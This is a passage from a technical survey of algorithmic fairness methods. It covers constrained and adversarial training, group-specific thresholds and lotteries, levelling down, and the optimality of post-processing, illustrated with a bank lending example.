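where θ* are the parameters of the unconstrained model and γ is the extra loss the bank will tolerate. This suits a firm that must show it caused as little disparity as its business needs allowed. A stricter version limits the loss for particular people, so that nobody in a chosen group loses an approval they would otherwise have had. The need for this arose in a test on bank marketing data, where the first method equalised the rates only by withdrawing positive predictions from the better-treated group. The stricter version instead gave more people in both groups a positive prediction, but with lower accuracy at the same level of fairness.

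Many methods turn the constraint into a penalty and minimise

loss + λ × disparity,

with λ fixed in advance. A penalty is easy to add to existing training code. But the λ that produces a given disparity depends on the dataset, so engineers have to find it by trial and error, whereas a constraint lets them state the tolerance directly. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, cite this as an argument for constraints. They also report that no existing algorithm comes with guarantees for constrained training of neural networks in general, and that the field has no standard method.

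*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) presents a method that trains the model against a smooth substitute for the real constraint but sets the penalty for each violation using the actual rates. The penalty keeps rising as long as the real disparity remains, even if the substitute is satisfied.

FairGBM applies this idea to gradient-boosted trees, a leading type of model for data in tables. Boosting builds a model in rounds, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. For equal opportunity, Cruz and colleagues replace the count of false negatives with the average of

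log(1 + e^(−f(x)))

over the people whose true outcome is positive, where f(x) is the model's predicted log-odds. This quantity falls smoothly as the model becomes more confident that the person will repay. In each round, the algorithm fits a tree that reduces the prediction loss plus the priced substitutes, then measures the real false negative rates and adjusts the prices. In the bank's original decisions, those rates were 16.7% and 50%, so the price would rise in proportion to the gap of 33.3 points.

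As with the reductions approach, the formal guarantee covers a random mixture of models, in this case the models from all the rounds. Storing the mixture takes no extra memory because a boosted model contains all its earlier versions. The final version alone often does about as well, though without the guarantee. It also outputs a score, so the bank can still choose a threshold.

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on US census data, where the task was to predict high incomes with equal false negative rates for men and women. On a scale where 100% means equal rates, FairGBM scored 99.3% and ordinary boosting 74.6%, with about the same accuracy. They also tested it on online applications for bank accounts, 1% of which were fraudulent, and allowed the model to block no more than 5% of honest customers. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud and scored 87.5% for equality of false positive rates across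 age groups. The grid search of Agarwal and colleagues scored 98.4% but caught only 23.7% of the fraud. The randomised method of Agarwal and colleagues could not be included because it produces no score that could be used to meet the 5% limit.

### Training against an adversary

A rate is only one way to detect a disparity. If the bank's decisions are independent of group membership, nobody can guess an applicant's group from them better than by chance. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, turn this into a training method with two models. The predictor, with parameters W, estimates the outcome. The adversary, with parameters U, receives the predictor's output and estimates A. Training looks for

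min over W, max over U of L_P(W) − α L_A(W, U),

where L_P and L_A are the losses of the predictor and the adversary, and α sets the importance of fairness. The adversary's parameters move to reduce its own loss, while the predictor's move to reduce L_P and increase L_A.

The adversary's inputs and training data determine the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so hiding differences that the outcome already reveals does not help the predictor. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people whose true outcome is positive. Zhang and colleagues also remove from each update of the predictor's weights W any component that would help the adversary.

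They prove that the predictor satisfies the criterion if training converges and the best possible adversary does no better than it could without the prediction. This holds because any remaining dependence on A would let the adversary achieve a lower loss. However, the convergence result assumes a loss shape that they acknowledge most uses of neural networks lack.

In their test on US income data, equalized odds between men and women reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

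| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The false negative rates became nearly equal mainly because the model missed more high-earning men. High-earning women were hardly better off.

Zhang and colleagues' first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. To get this result, they had to increase α gradually while reducing the size of the training steps. They call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy" because poor settings quickly make it diverge.

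Later work has not removed this instability. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared adversarial training with two penalty methods on the same income dataset. The penalties left average demographic parity gaps of 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points, with standard deviations of about one point. The adversarial method left a gap of 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and was less accurate. The paper proposes one of the two penalties, so the adversarial baseline may not have been tuned as carefully, but the large variation between runs fits the earlier reports. *FairITR* (2026), which trains rules for choosing patients' treatments, adds a covariance penalty to its adversary to guard against instability.

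### Fairness without training for each task

All these methods assume that the bank trains a model for its own task. But developers train a tabular foundation model once, on a very large number of tables. A user then supplies some labelled records as context, and the model predicts the outcomes of new cases in a single pass, with no change to its parameters. A bank that uses such a model therefore has no training run in which to impose a constraint.

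*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) moves the adversary into the original training. For each synthetic table, the method picks a random column to serve as the protected attribute and, if it is numerical, divides its values into groups. One part of the network predicts the outcome and another predicts the chosen attribute. A gradient reversal layer between the attribute predictor and the shared network multiplies the training signal by −1, so the shared network learns to remove the group information that the attribute predictor learns to find. Because the chosen column keeps changing, the model learns to remove information about whichever attribute the user marks. A bank can mark sex in its context records and get fairer predictions without retraining the model or knowing the sex of new applicants.

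Kenfack and colleagues evaluated the model on 120 tasks built from US census data. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, it reduced disparity by 32% to 75% and accuracy by 2% to 11%. It did not always beat methods trained for a single task. In one test with age as the protected attribute, the reductions approach achieved better trade-offs for equal opportunity and equalized odds.

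This removes the need to retrain for each dataset and each protected attribute, which had been one of the main disadvantages of in-processing. But it gives the bank less control over the outcome. The importance given to fairness is fixed during the original training, so a user can only choose among versions that the developers have already trained, and none of them guarantees a particular tolerance. The adversary also does not see the true outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, this corresponds to demographic parity, although the gaps in error rates fell as well.

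### What the constraint can do during training

The main argument for in-processing concerns models with limited capacity. Suppose the bank wants a scorecard with only five features. Ordinary training picks the five that predict repayment best overall, even if they predict it poorly in group 1. Training under a constraint can replace one of them with a feature that predicts repayment better in group 1. Adjusting the thresholds after ordinary training cannot recover the information in that feature. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) states that in-processing generally offers the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, but Cruz and Hardt's experiments call this ranking into question. The argument about limited capacity also weakens as models become flexible enough to use all the available information.

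In-processing can also change what a model represents internally, which matters if other systems reuse those representations. Kenfack and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recover the protected attribute from their model's internal representation. They scored these classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing. The AUC was 0.78 with the raw data and 0.54 with the representation from the version that gave fairness the most weight. A version that gave fairness less weight kept most of the information useful for predicting the outcome, and the AUC for that prediction fell only from 0.83 to 0.81.

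Finally, a constrained model can be attribute-blind. The prices in the reductions approach depend on A, but they enter through the training costs, so the model itself need not take A as an input. With a surcharge of δ on approvals in group 0 and an equal discount in group 1, the best attribute-blind rule approves someone with features x if their probability of repaying exceeds

1/2 + (δ/2) [P(A = 0 | x) − P(A = 1 | x)].

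If δ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.58 for people whose features make them 90% likely to belong to group 0, and 0.42 for those whose features make them 90% likely to belong to group 1. The threshold depends on how typical a person's features are of each group, which has side effects for people who are atypical of their own group.

### Access and retraining

These benefits require control over training. The reductions approach needs only an algorithm that accepts weights, but most other methods suit particular types of model. The covariance constraint remains convex only for certain classifiers, and adversarial debiasing requires a predictor that learns by gradient descent. Training an attribute-blind model still requires records of A.

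Changing the criterion or tolerance usually means training again, which takes more computation for larger models. Several recent methods reduce this computation. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains a single network whose parameters can move along a line between an accurate version and a fair one, so the user can pick a point on the line when making predictions. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* combines in-processing with post-processing. Its training procedure finds the group thresholds that would give demographic parity, then reshapes the features so that borderline people's scores lie close to those thresholds. This recovers more accuracy when the thresholds are later moved to relax the constraint. On a summary measure of the whole trade-off curve, the method beat ordinary post-processing on all four datasets tested, and beat one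 of the two in-processing methods it was compared with on three of them. It handles only two groups and does not yet cover equalized odds.

### When the constraint fails on new data

Training enforces a constraint on the training records, but the bank needs it to hold for future applicants. For the reductions approach, the possible difference between the constraint violations in these two groups of people typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training records in each protected group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest group. Flexible models can also memorise their training data and satisfy the constraint only there.

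In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with three different fairness penalties. In every case, disparity was higher on new data than in training, especially when there were few training records. With some penalties, this gap was twice as large as with ordinary training. The penalised models' training results are therefore a poor guide to how they will behave, although the models were not necessarily less fair overall.

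Missing group labels make this worse. *FRAPPE* (2023) tested a penalty on income data in which only 0.1% of the training records, a few dozen people, included the protected attribute. The disparity among those people soon vanished, but the disparity on new data kept growing as training continued.

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that adding a constraint sometimes increased disparity on new data, and that tuning the model on held-out records did not solve the problem. A penalty that reduced disparity for one attribute could also increase it for another. In a test on chest X-rays, a penalty that made accuracy more equal between men and women made it less equal between age groups.

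## Post-processing: changing the decisions made from a score

Post-processing keeps the finished model and changes only the rule that turns its output into decisions. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the best such rule for equalized odds and for equal opportunity.

### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

The simplest case is a model that outputs only a decision, Ŷ. A derived predictor Ỹ can then depend on nothing except Ŷ, the group and chance, so four probabilities describe it completely:

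p(ŷ, a) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a), for ŷ = 0 or 1 and a = 0 or 1.

For example, p(1, 0) is the chance that a member of group 0 whom the model approves actually gets the loan. The group's new error rates follow from the old ones:

new FPRₐ = p(1, a) FPRₐ + p(0, a) (1 − FPRₐ)

new TPRₐ = p(1, a) TPRₐ + p(0, a) (1 − TPRₐ).

Varying the two probabilities between 0 and 1 gives every pair of true and false positive rates that the bank can reach for that group. On a plot of one rate against the other, these pairs fill a parallelogram whose corners correspond to refusing everyone, following the model, reversing every decision and approving everyone.

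Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie inside both parallelograms. Among these shared points, the bank wants the one with the lowest expected cost. The cost and the fairness conditions are all linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly and exactly.

Suppose half of each group would repay. The model has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% in group 0, and rates of 30% and 70% in group 1. Its accuracy is therefore 80% in group 0 and 70% in group 1. Group 1's parallelogram lies entirely inside group 0's, so the shared points are simply the ones that group 1 can reach. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best of them is (0.3, 0.7), where group 1 already is. To move group 0 there, the bank reverses one in six of its decisions about group 0, chosen at random:

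0.2 × 5/6 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.3 and 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7.

For 600 applicants in group 0, this has the following effect.

| Group 0 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers who get a loan | 240 | 210 |
| Repayers who get no loan | 60 | 90 |
| Defaulters who get a loan | 60 | 90 |
| Defaulters who get no loan | 240 | 210 |

The bank reverses 100 decisions, of which 80 were correct. Accuracy in group 0 falls from 80% to 70%, and group 1 gains nothing because none of the decisions about its members change. Weighting the two kinds of mistake differently would not help group 1 either, because every pair of error rates that equalized odds allows was already available to group 1 without the constraint.

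### Thresholds for each group

A score gives the bank better options than a decision does because it carries more information. Each threshold on the score produces one point on a group's ROC curve. The bank can also reach any point on the straight line between two of these points by choosing at random between their thresholds for each applicant. The points it can reach this way fill the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it.

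Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, and so the same height on the plot. The bank picks a target rate and finds the threshold in each group that produces it. If the ROC curves are continuous, such a threshold always exists, so two fixed thresholds are enough and no decision depends on chance. The expected cost is a convex function of the target rate, so the bank can find the best target by comparing the costs at two candidate rates, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

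Equalized odds also requires the groups to have the same false positive rate. Fixed thresholds can equalize both rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the two corners, where the bank refuses everyone or approves everyone, or at a point with a poor trade-off between the two errors. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) adds that with more than two groups, the curves are very unlikely to share any point besides the corners.

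The bank must therefore choose a point that lies under all the curves. The best one is on the upper edge of this region, which at each false positive rate follows whichever group's curve is lowest. The bank can use a single threshold for the group whose curve is lowest at the chosen point. For every other group, the point lies below the group's own curve, and the bank reaches it by using two thresholds. It refuses applicants below the lower threshold, approves those above the upper one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability.

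The bank with four score values has two very different ways to satisfy equalized odds exactly. Both have an accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 70% for a common threshold of 0.5.

| | Strict version | Generous version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.8, and eight in nine people with 0.6 |
| Approved in group 1 | Scores 0.8 and 0.6, and one in nine people with 0.4 | Scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 |
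| False positive rate, both groups | 20% | 46.7% |
| True positive rate, both groups | 53.3% | 80% |
| Loans granted | 733 | 1,267 |

With so few score values, the ROC curves consist of only a handful of points. Even equal opportunity would require a lottery here, because except for thresholds that approve or refuse everyone, no threshold in group 0 has the same true positive rate as a threshold in group 1.

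### Allowing a small gap

If the bank can tolerate a small difference between the groups, it may not need the lottery. Cruz and Hardt give each group its own point (FPRₐ, TPRₐ) and solve

minimise c_FP P(Y = 0) FPR + c_FN P(Y = 1) (1 − TPR)

subject to

- (FPRₐ, TPRₐ) lies in the convex hull of group a's ROC curve, for every group a
- |FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b.

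Here c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and r is the tolerance. FPR and TPR without subscripts are the rates for the whole population. FPR is the average of the group false positive rates, weighted by each group's share of the defaulters, and TPR is the average of the group true positive rates, weighted by each group's share of the repayers. A curve measured on real data has finitely many points, so its hull is a polygon and the problem is again a linear programme. Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds, and a large enough r removes the fairness constraint and gives the rule with the lowest cost.

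Cruz and Hardt illustrate this with an example in which exact equality requires random decisions for some groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, each group's point moves back to the edge of its own hull, and the best solution no longer uses randomness.

The same thing happens at the bank with a tolerance of 3.3 points, where the best solutions are the earlier threshold pairs of 0.5 and 0.3 and of 0.7 and 0.5, each with 67% accuracy. A looser tolerance does not always remove the need for a lottery, though. At five points, the best accuracy is 67.2%, but reaching it requires a lottery again because a four-valued score offers so few thresholds. The bank could reasonably give up 0.2 points of accuracy to avoid the lottery.

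### The credit score case

Hardt and colleagues' study of US credit scores also shows how each criterion sets the thresholds used to calculate the profit figures. The protected attribute had four values: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, corresponded to a default rate of 18%, so Hardt and colleagues set the lender's break-even point at a non-default rate of 82%. This makes a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as turning away a good customer.

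| Rule | How it sets the thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everybody, at which 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two thresholds for each race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
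| Demographic parity | The same share of each race qualifies | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this pattern.

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts default best for the white majority. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away more of the white applicants who would default, whereas equalized odds makes the lender classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the score works worst. The lender also becomes more cautious, and applicants of every race who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

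The profit figures are more useful for illustrating the criteria than for predicting a real lender's losses. The 18% default rate counts defaults on any account a person holds, while the rate on individual new loans at the same score was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

Hardt and colleagues regard the cost to the lender as an advantage. An unconstrained lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, and poor predictions harm the group's members. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for one group reduce the lender's profits from every group. In the yes-or-no example, if group 1 made up only 5% of applicants, equalized odds would still lower overall accuracy from 79.5% to 70%, so the bank would have a strong reason to collect better data on group 1. In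 the meantime, however, equalized odds also harms the repayers in group 0 who lose their loans. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

### Other ways to adjust a score

Benítez-Peña and colleagues mention two alternatives to group thresholds, reject option classification and calibrated equalized odds. Reject option classification changes only the uncertain decisions, those with scores in a band around the ordinary threshold. It approves everyone in the band who belongs to the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone in the band who belongs to the other group. If the band covered the bank's scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the bank would approve 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, compared with 70% and 30% before. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3 would produce the same decisions, so reject option classification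 is a restricted form of group thresholds in which the bank chooses only the width of the band. A symmetric band cannot produce the more accurate threshold pairs of 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.7 and 0.5.

Calibrated equalized odds keeps the score calibrated and equalises only one measure of error, such as the average score of repayers. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of the better-off group with that group's base rate. This cannot always equalise the measure. For example, the bank's repayers in group 1 average only 0.50, and replacing scores in group 0 with its base rate of 0.6 can never bring the average of that group's repayers below 0.6.

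For demographic parity, the bank can look for the smallest change to the scores that makes them independent of group:

minimise E[(R − T(R, A))²], subject to T(R, A) being independent of A.

This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. The solution resembles Feldman and colleagues' repair of features, but it changes only the final score and uses a weighted average of the groups' values at each rank instead of the median. Xian and colleagues (2023) use optimal transport to work out the lowest possible error rate under demographic parity with several groups and more than two outcomes.

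Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend post-processing to several criteria at once. They want to include predictive parity, which requires the same PPV in every group. Because PPV is a ratio, it does not fit directly into a linear programme. If π is a group's base rate and every group's PPV must lie within δ/2 of a common value q, the upper limit is

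π TPR / [π TPR + (1 − π) FPR] ≤ q + δ/2.

For a fixed q, multiplying both sides by the denominator makes this linear. Jiang and Dobriban therefore solve a linear programme for each value of q on a grid and keep the best result. They then build a rule that has the chosen error rates and randomly overrides as few of an ordinary threshold rule's decisions as possible.

The method was tested with a tolerance of five points each for demographic parity, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPV. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 68% to 61%, and the method overrode 6% of decisions. On US census income data with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, and the method overrode 3%. The PPV gap averaged seven points on both datasets, slightly above the tolerance. An idealised version given the test outcomes reached 62% accuracy on COMPAS and 69% on the census data, so nearly all the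 lost accuracy comes from the constraints rather than from the way the method enforces them.

Some combinations reduce accuracy far more. When Jiang and Dobriban also equalised the true positive rate, the PPV and the share of refused people who would have had a positive outcome, accuracy on the income data fell from 78% to 57%, even with a tolerance of ten points. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) addresses the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity differently. It equalises error rates by randomised post-processing, which it describes as a standard tool, and then removes the remaining conflict by changing the stakes of the decision, which changes how people behave.

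### Deciding by lottery

A bank that uses a lottery to decide who gets a loan cannot give the losing applicants a reason based on their finances. Small and colleagues examined this problem with a lottery that satisfied equalized odds, using the same credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 on the dataset's scale both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with the lower score was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one with a score of 25. Black applicants in the lottery had a 97.2% chance, and neither group could have the other's lottery odds.

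Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. With the four curves they tried, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 was 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.016 percentage points. This is expected because a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate and its two error rates, and equalized odds keeps the error rates almost the same whatever curve the bank uses.

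A smooth curve still leaves decisions partly to chance, because it amounts to drawing each applicant's threshold at random from a continuous range. It can also be steep. With one of the curves, a black applicant's chance of approval could rise at a rate of up to 42 percentage points for each extra point of credit score. A bank that objects to randomness itself would do better to allow a small tolerance or choose equal opportunity, which usually requires no randomness.

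Lotteries also occur outside post-processing, since Agarwal and colleagues' mixture of trained models gives random decisions too. Another method might satisfy equalized odds without visible randomness, for instance by refusing applicants in group 0 whose account numbers end in certain digits, but its decisions would be just as arbitrary. If the score already contains all the information about repayment in the available data, every classifier that satisfies exact equalized odds has to make worse decisions than necessary about the better-predicted group, whether or not it uses a lottery.

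A related objection applies to group thresholds that involve no randomness. If the bank uses thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, an applicant with a score of 0.4 gets a loan in group 1 but not in group 0. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this as a conflict with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. They note that strict parity between groups often requires such differences when the groups' scores are distributed differently. The objection therefore applies mainly to the parity constraint. Post-processing makes the unequal treatment explicit, which may create legal problems, whereas an attribute-blind model trained under the same constraint can produce it through features that correlate with group membership.

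### Making one group worse off

In the yes-or-no example, enforcing equalized odds took loans away from repayers in group 0 without helping anyone in group 1. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from philosophy for reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off with no benefit to anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts the risk of lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. A hospital can catch more of these cases by flagging more black patients as high-risk, but this also causes more false alarms. At some point it will judge any further false alarms unacceptable, and then it can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients.

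Methods often raise the worse-off group's rate and lower the other group's, because they look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. Changing the most uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Changing some decisions in each group therefore usually loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by raising the worse-off group's rate.

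Suppose the bank in the yes-or-no example wants equal opportunity instead of equalized odds, and the groups are the same size. It could randomly cancel one in eight approvals in group 0, or randomly approve a third of the people it refuses in group 1.

| | Lower group 0 | Raise group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, both groups | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate, group 0 | 17.5% | 20% |
| False positive rate, group 1 | 30% | 53.3% |
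| Overall accuracy | 73.1% | 71.7% |

A bank that maximises accuracy would lower group 0's rate, which helps no repayer in group 1. But if refusing a repayer costs more than about 1.3 times as much as making a bad loan, raising group 1's rate is cheaper. Some levelling down under equal opportunity therefore comes from treating all errors as equally costly when they are not. Under equalized odds, group 1 cannot gain in this example at any cost ratio.

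The objection also applies to pre-processing and in-processing. Mittelstadt and colleagues applied the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues to US census income data. When it equalised approval rates or true positive rates, women's rates rose and men's fell. When it equalised the rate of correct negative decisions, women's rate fell. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing also lowered the better-off group's rate while raising the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that such results do not show whether lowering the better-off group's rate was necessary to help the other group. They criticise the common practice of reporting only the size of the gap, which hides who gained and who lost.

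Training under a constraint can do even more damage. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with fairness penalties on photographs of celebrities' faces. As the penalty increased, the gap in true positive rates narrowed, but accuracy fell even for the group where it was already lowest. They attribute this to large neural networks' ability to fit their training data almost perfectly. A model that makes no errors on its training data already has equal error rates there, so the penalty has nothing useful to correct. The penalty can still shrink the gap on new data by making the model worse for everyone, since random guessing satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. Post-processing avoids this cause if the bank sets its thresholds on records it did not use for training.

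A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, would accept levelling down even when nobody benefits. Others might accept it as a means to another end. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to any couples until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Both places treated everyone equally, but with opposite aims. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning, because developers who enforce a fairness measure seldom have any such wider aim.

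Scarcity is a better defence of levelling down, at least in lending. If the bank has money for only 700 loans, an extra loan to group 1 means one fewer for group 0, so somebody benefits from the loss. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that a fixed budget makes unavoidable from those that the fairness method adds. Levelling down is harder to defend in diagnosis unless follow-up appointments are limited, because detecting cancer in one patient does not in itself prevent a hospital from detecting it in another.

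Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates across groups with a minimum rate for every group, such as a true positive rate of at least 80%. Making a group worse off does not help a bank meet this constraint. They enforce it by post-processing, adjusting each group's threshold separately. On the census income data, raising the minimum approval rate increased women's rate until it matched men's, after which both rose together. Reaching parity this way typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity does. But they could also stop earlier, when women's approval rate reached the level it would have under ordinary demographic parity. This left men's rate unchanged and kept more accuracy than demographic parity, although a gap between men's and women's rates remained.

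The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) lets users set minimum rates or combine an ordinary equality constraint with a ban on levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a similar combination, in which groups must fare equally well but none may fall below its own baseline.

A bank can meet any minimum approval rate or true positive rate by approving everyone. *Resource-constrained Fairness* argues that limited resources normally rule this out. Setting a minimum precision (another name for PPV) can also help, and OxonFair supports this. In the yes-or-no example, raising group 1's true positive rate to 80% would mean lending to more than half of its defaulters, and its precision, the share of its loans that borrowers repay, would fall from 70% to 60%. A bank that also required a precision of at least 70% in every group could not do this, and would need a better model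 to help group 1.

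## The argument for separating prediction from fairness

Post-processing uses only the score and the group, whereas the other two families can draw on everything in an applicant's record. It would be natural to expect them to find better fair rules. Hardt and colleagues proved that in an ideal case they cannot. The argument has four premises:

1. The fairness criterion depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and groups.
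2. The cost of a decision depends only on the decision and the outcome.
3. The score is the Bayes-optimal score, r*(x, a).
4. The decision rule may use the protected attribute and chance.

Some derived predictor is therefore at least as good as every other rule that satisfies the criterion, regardless of how each was trained.

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion that meets the first premise "oblivious" because it doesn't depend on the features. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all oblivious, but individual fairness is not, because it requires comparing people's features.

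### Redrawing the features

The proof converts any fair rule into a derived predictor with the same results. Suppose a rule f(x, a) satisfies the criterion. For an applicant from group a with score r, the new rule replaces their real features with features x′ drawn at random from the people in group a who also have score r, and makes the decision f(x′, a). The new rule uses only the score, the group and chance.

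At each score, the new rule approves the same share of each group as the old one. A Bayes-optimal score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment, so the old rule could not have picked out better risks among people in the same group with the same score. Decisions, outcomes and groups therefore have the same joint distribution under both rules. The expected loss is also the same, and the new rule satisfies any oblivious criterion that the old one did.

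In the example of the bank with four score values, 300 applicants in group 0 have a score of 0.6, and 180 of them repay. Suppose a fair rule approves the 200 homeowners among the 300 applicants and refuses the 100 tenants. If the score takes home ownership into account, 60% of the homeowners repay, so the rule lends to 120 repayers and 80 defaulters. A lottery that approves each of the 300 applicants with probability two-thirds has the same expected result.

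Now suppose the score does not account for home ownership, and 70% of the homeowners repay but only 40% of the tenants. The total is still 180 out of 300, so the score remains calibrated. But approving the homeowners means lending to 140 repayers and 60 defaulters, which the lottery cannot match. The proof therefore needs more than calibration within groups, although a score can serve many fairness rules under conditions weaker than full optimality.

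The lottery is used only for the proof. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the best derived predictor uses the group thresholds described in the previous section and randomizes only where the ROC curves require it.

Obliviousness also prevents the second stage from distinguishing some cases in which the fairness correction has different effects. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary populations. In the first, a feature such as financial activity is related to group only through repayment. The optimal score combines this feature with an adjustment for group membership, which is something like profiling, and removing the adjustment produces equalized odds. In the second, a person's wealth determines their chance of repaying, whatever their group. The optimal score is wealth, and equalized odds requires adding an adjustment for group, so equally wealthy people are treated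 differently. The joint distribution of outcomes, groups, optimal scores and corrected scores is identical in the two populations, so a second stage that has only these data must treat them alike.

### When the score is only nearly optimal

No bank has the Bayes-optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect ones. Let R be the bank's score and R* the optimal one. If no single mistake costs more than 1, the best equalized odds rule derived from R has an expected cost of at most

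(lowest possible cost under equalized odds) + 2√2 × d(R, R*),

and the same bound holds for equal opportunity. Here d is the conditional Kolmogorov distance. To find it, divide people into four categories: repayers in group 0, defaulters in group 0, repayers in group 1 and defaulters in group 1. For each category and every possible threshold, compare the share of people above the threshold under the two scores. The distance is the largest difference anywhere.

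The constant comes from the geometry of the ROC curves. At the same threshold, each error rate differs by at most d between the two scores, so every point on an optimal curve has a point on the bank's curve within √2 × d. These nearby points may differ between the groups, but some point within 2d of the optimal one is available to both. Using that point instead of the optimal one raises the expected cost by at most √2 times the distance between them.

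If the largest difference is two percentage points, the fair rule makes at most 5.7 points more errors than the best possible one. But this bound soon stops being useful as the difference grows. In the bank's example, the best rule under equalized odds is 66.7% accurate, and approving everyone, which also satisfies equalized odds, is 50% accurate. Once the largest difference exceeds about 5.9 points, the bound no longer rules out a result as bad as approving everyone.

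Hardt and colleagues describe closeness in this sense as a rather weak requirement. It concerns whole distributions, so swapping the scores of two repayers in the same group makes no difference. The distance can also overstate the problem. Halving every score could make it large, even though the ROC curves would not change and the bank could halve its thresholds to match. The bank cannot calculate the distance because it does not know the optimal score. The theorem therefore supports investing in a better score, but the bank cannot use it to determine when its score is good enough.

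### The exact rule

The redrawing proof shows that a good derived predictor exists but doesn't give a formula for it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives a formula from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. In the paper's notation, η_a(x) is the Bayes-optimal score r*(x, a) and p_a is group a's share of the population.

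Approving an applicant is correct with probability η_a(x) and wrong with probability 1 − η_a(x). Compared with a refusal, it therefore adds 2η_a(x) − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. It also affects the demographic parity gap, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0). Approving someone in group 1 raises the gap in proportion to 1/p₁, and approving someone in group 0 lowers it in proportion to 1/p₀. Since 2a − 1 equals 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, a single weight covers both cases:

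w(a) = (2a − 1)/p_a.

The best rule approves an applicant when the gain in accuracy exceeds t times the effect on the gap, 2η_a(x) − 1 > t w(a). Rearranging gives

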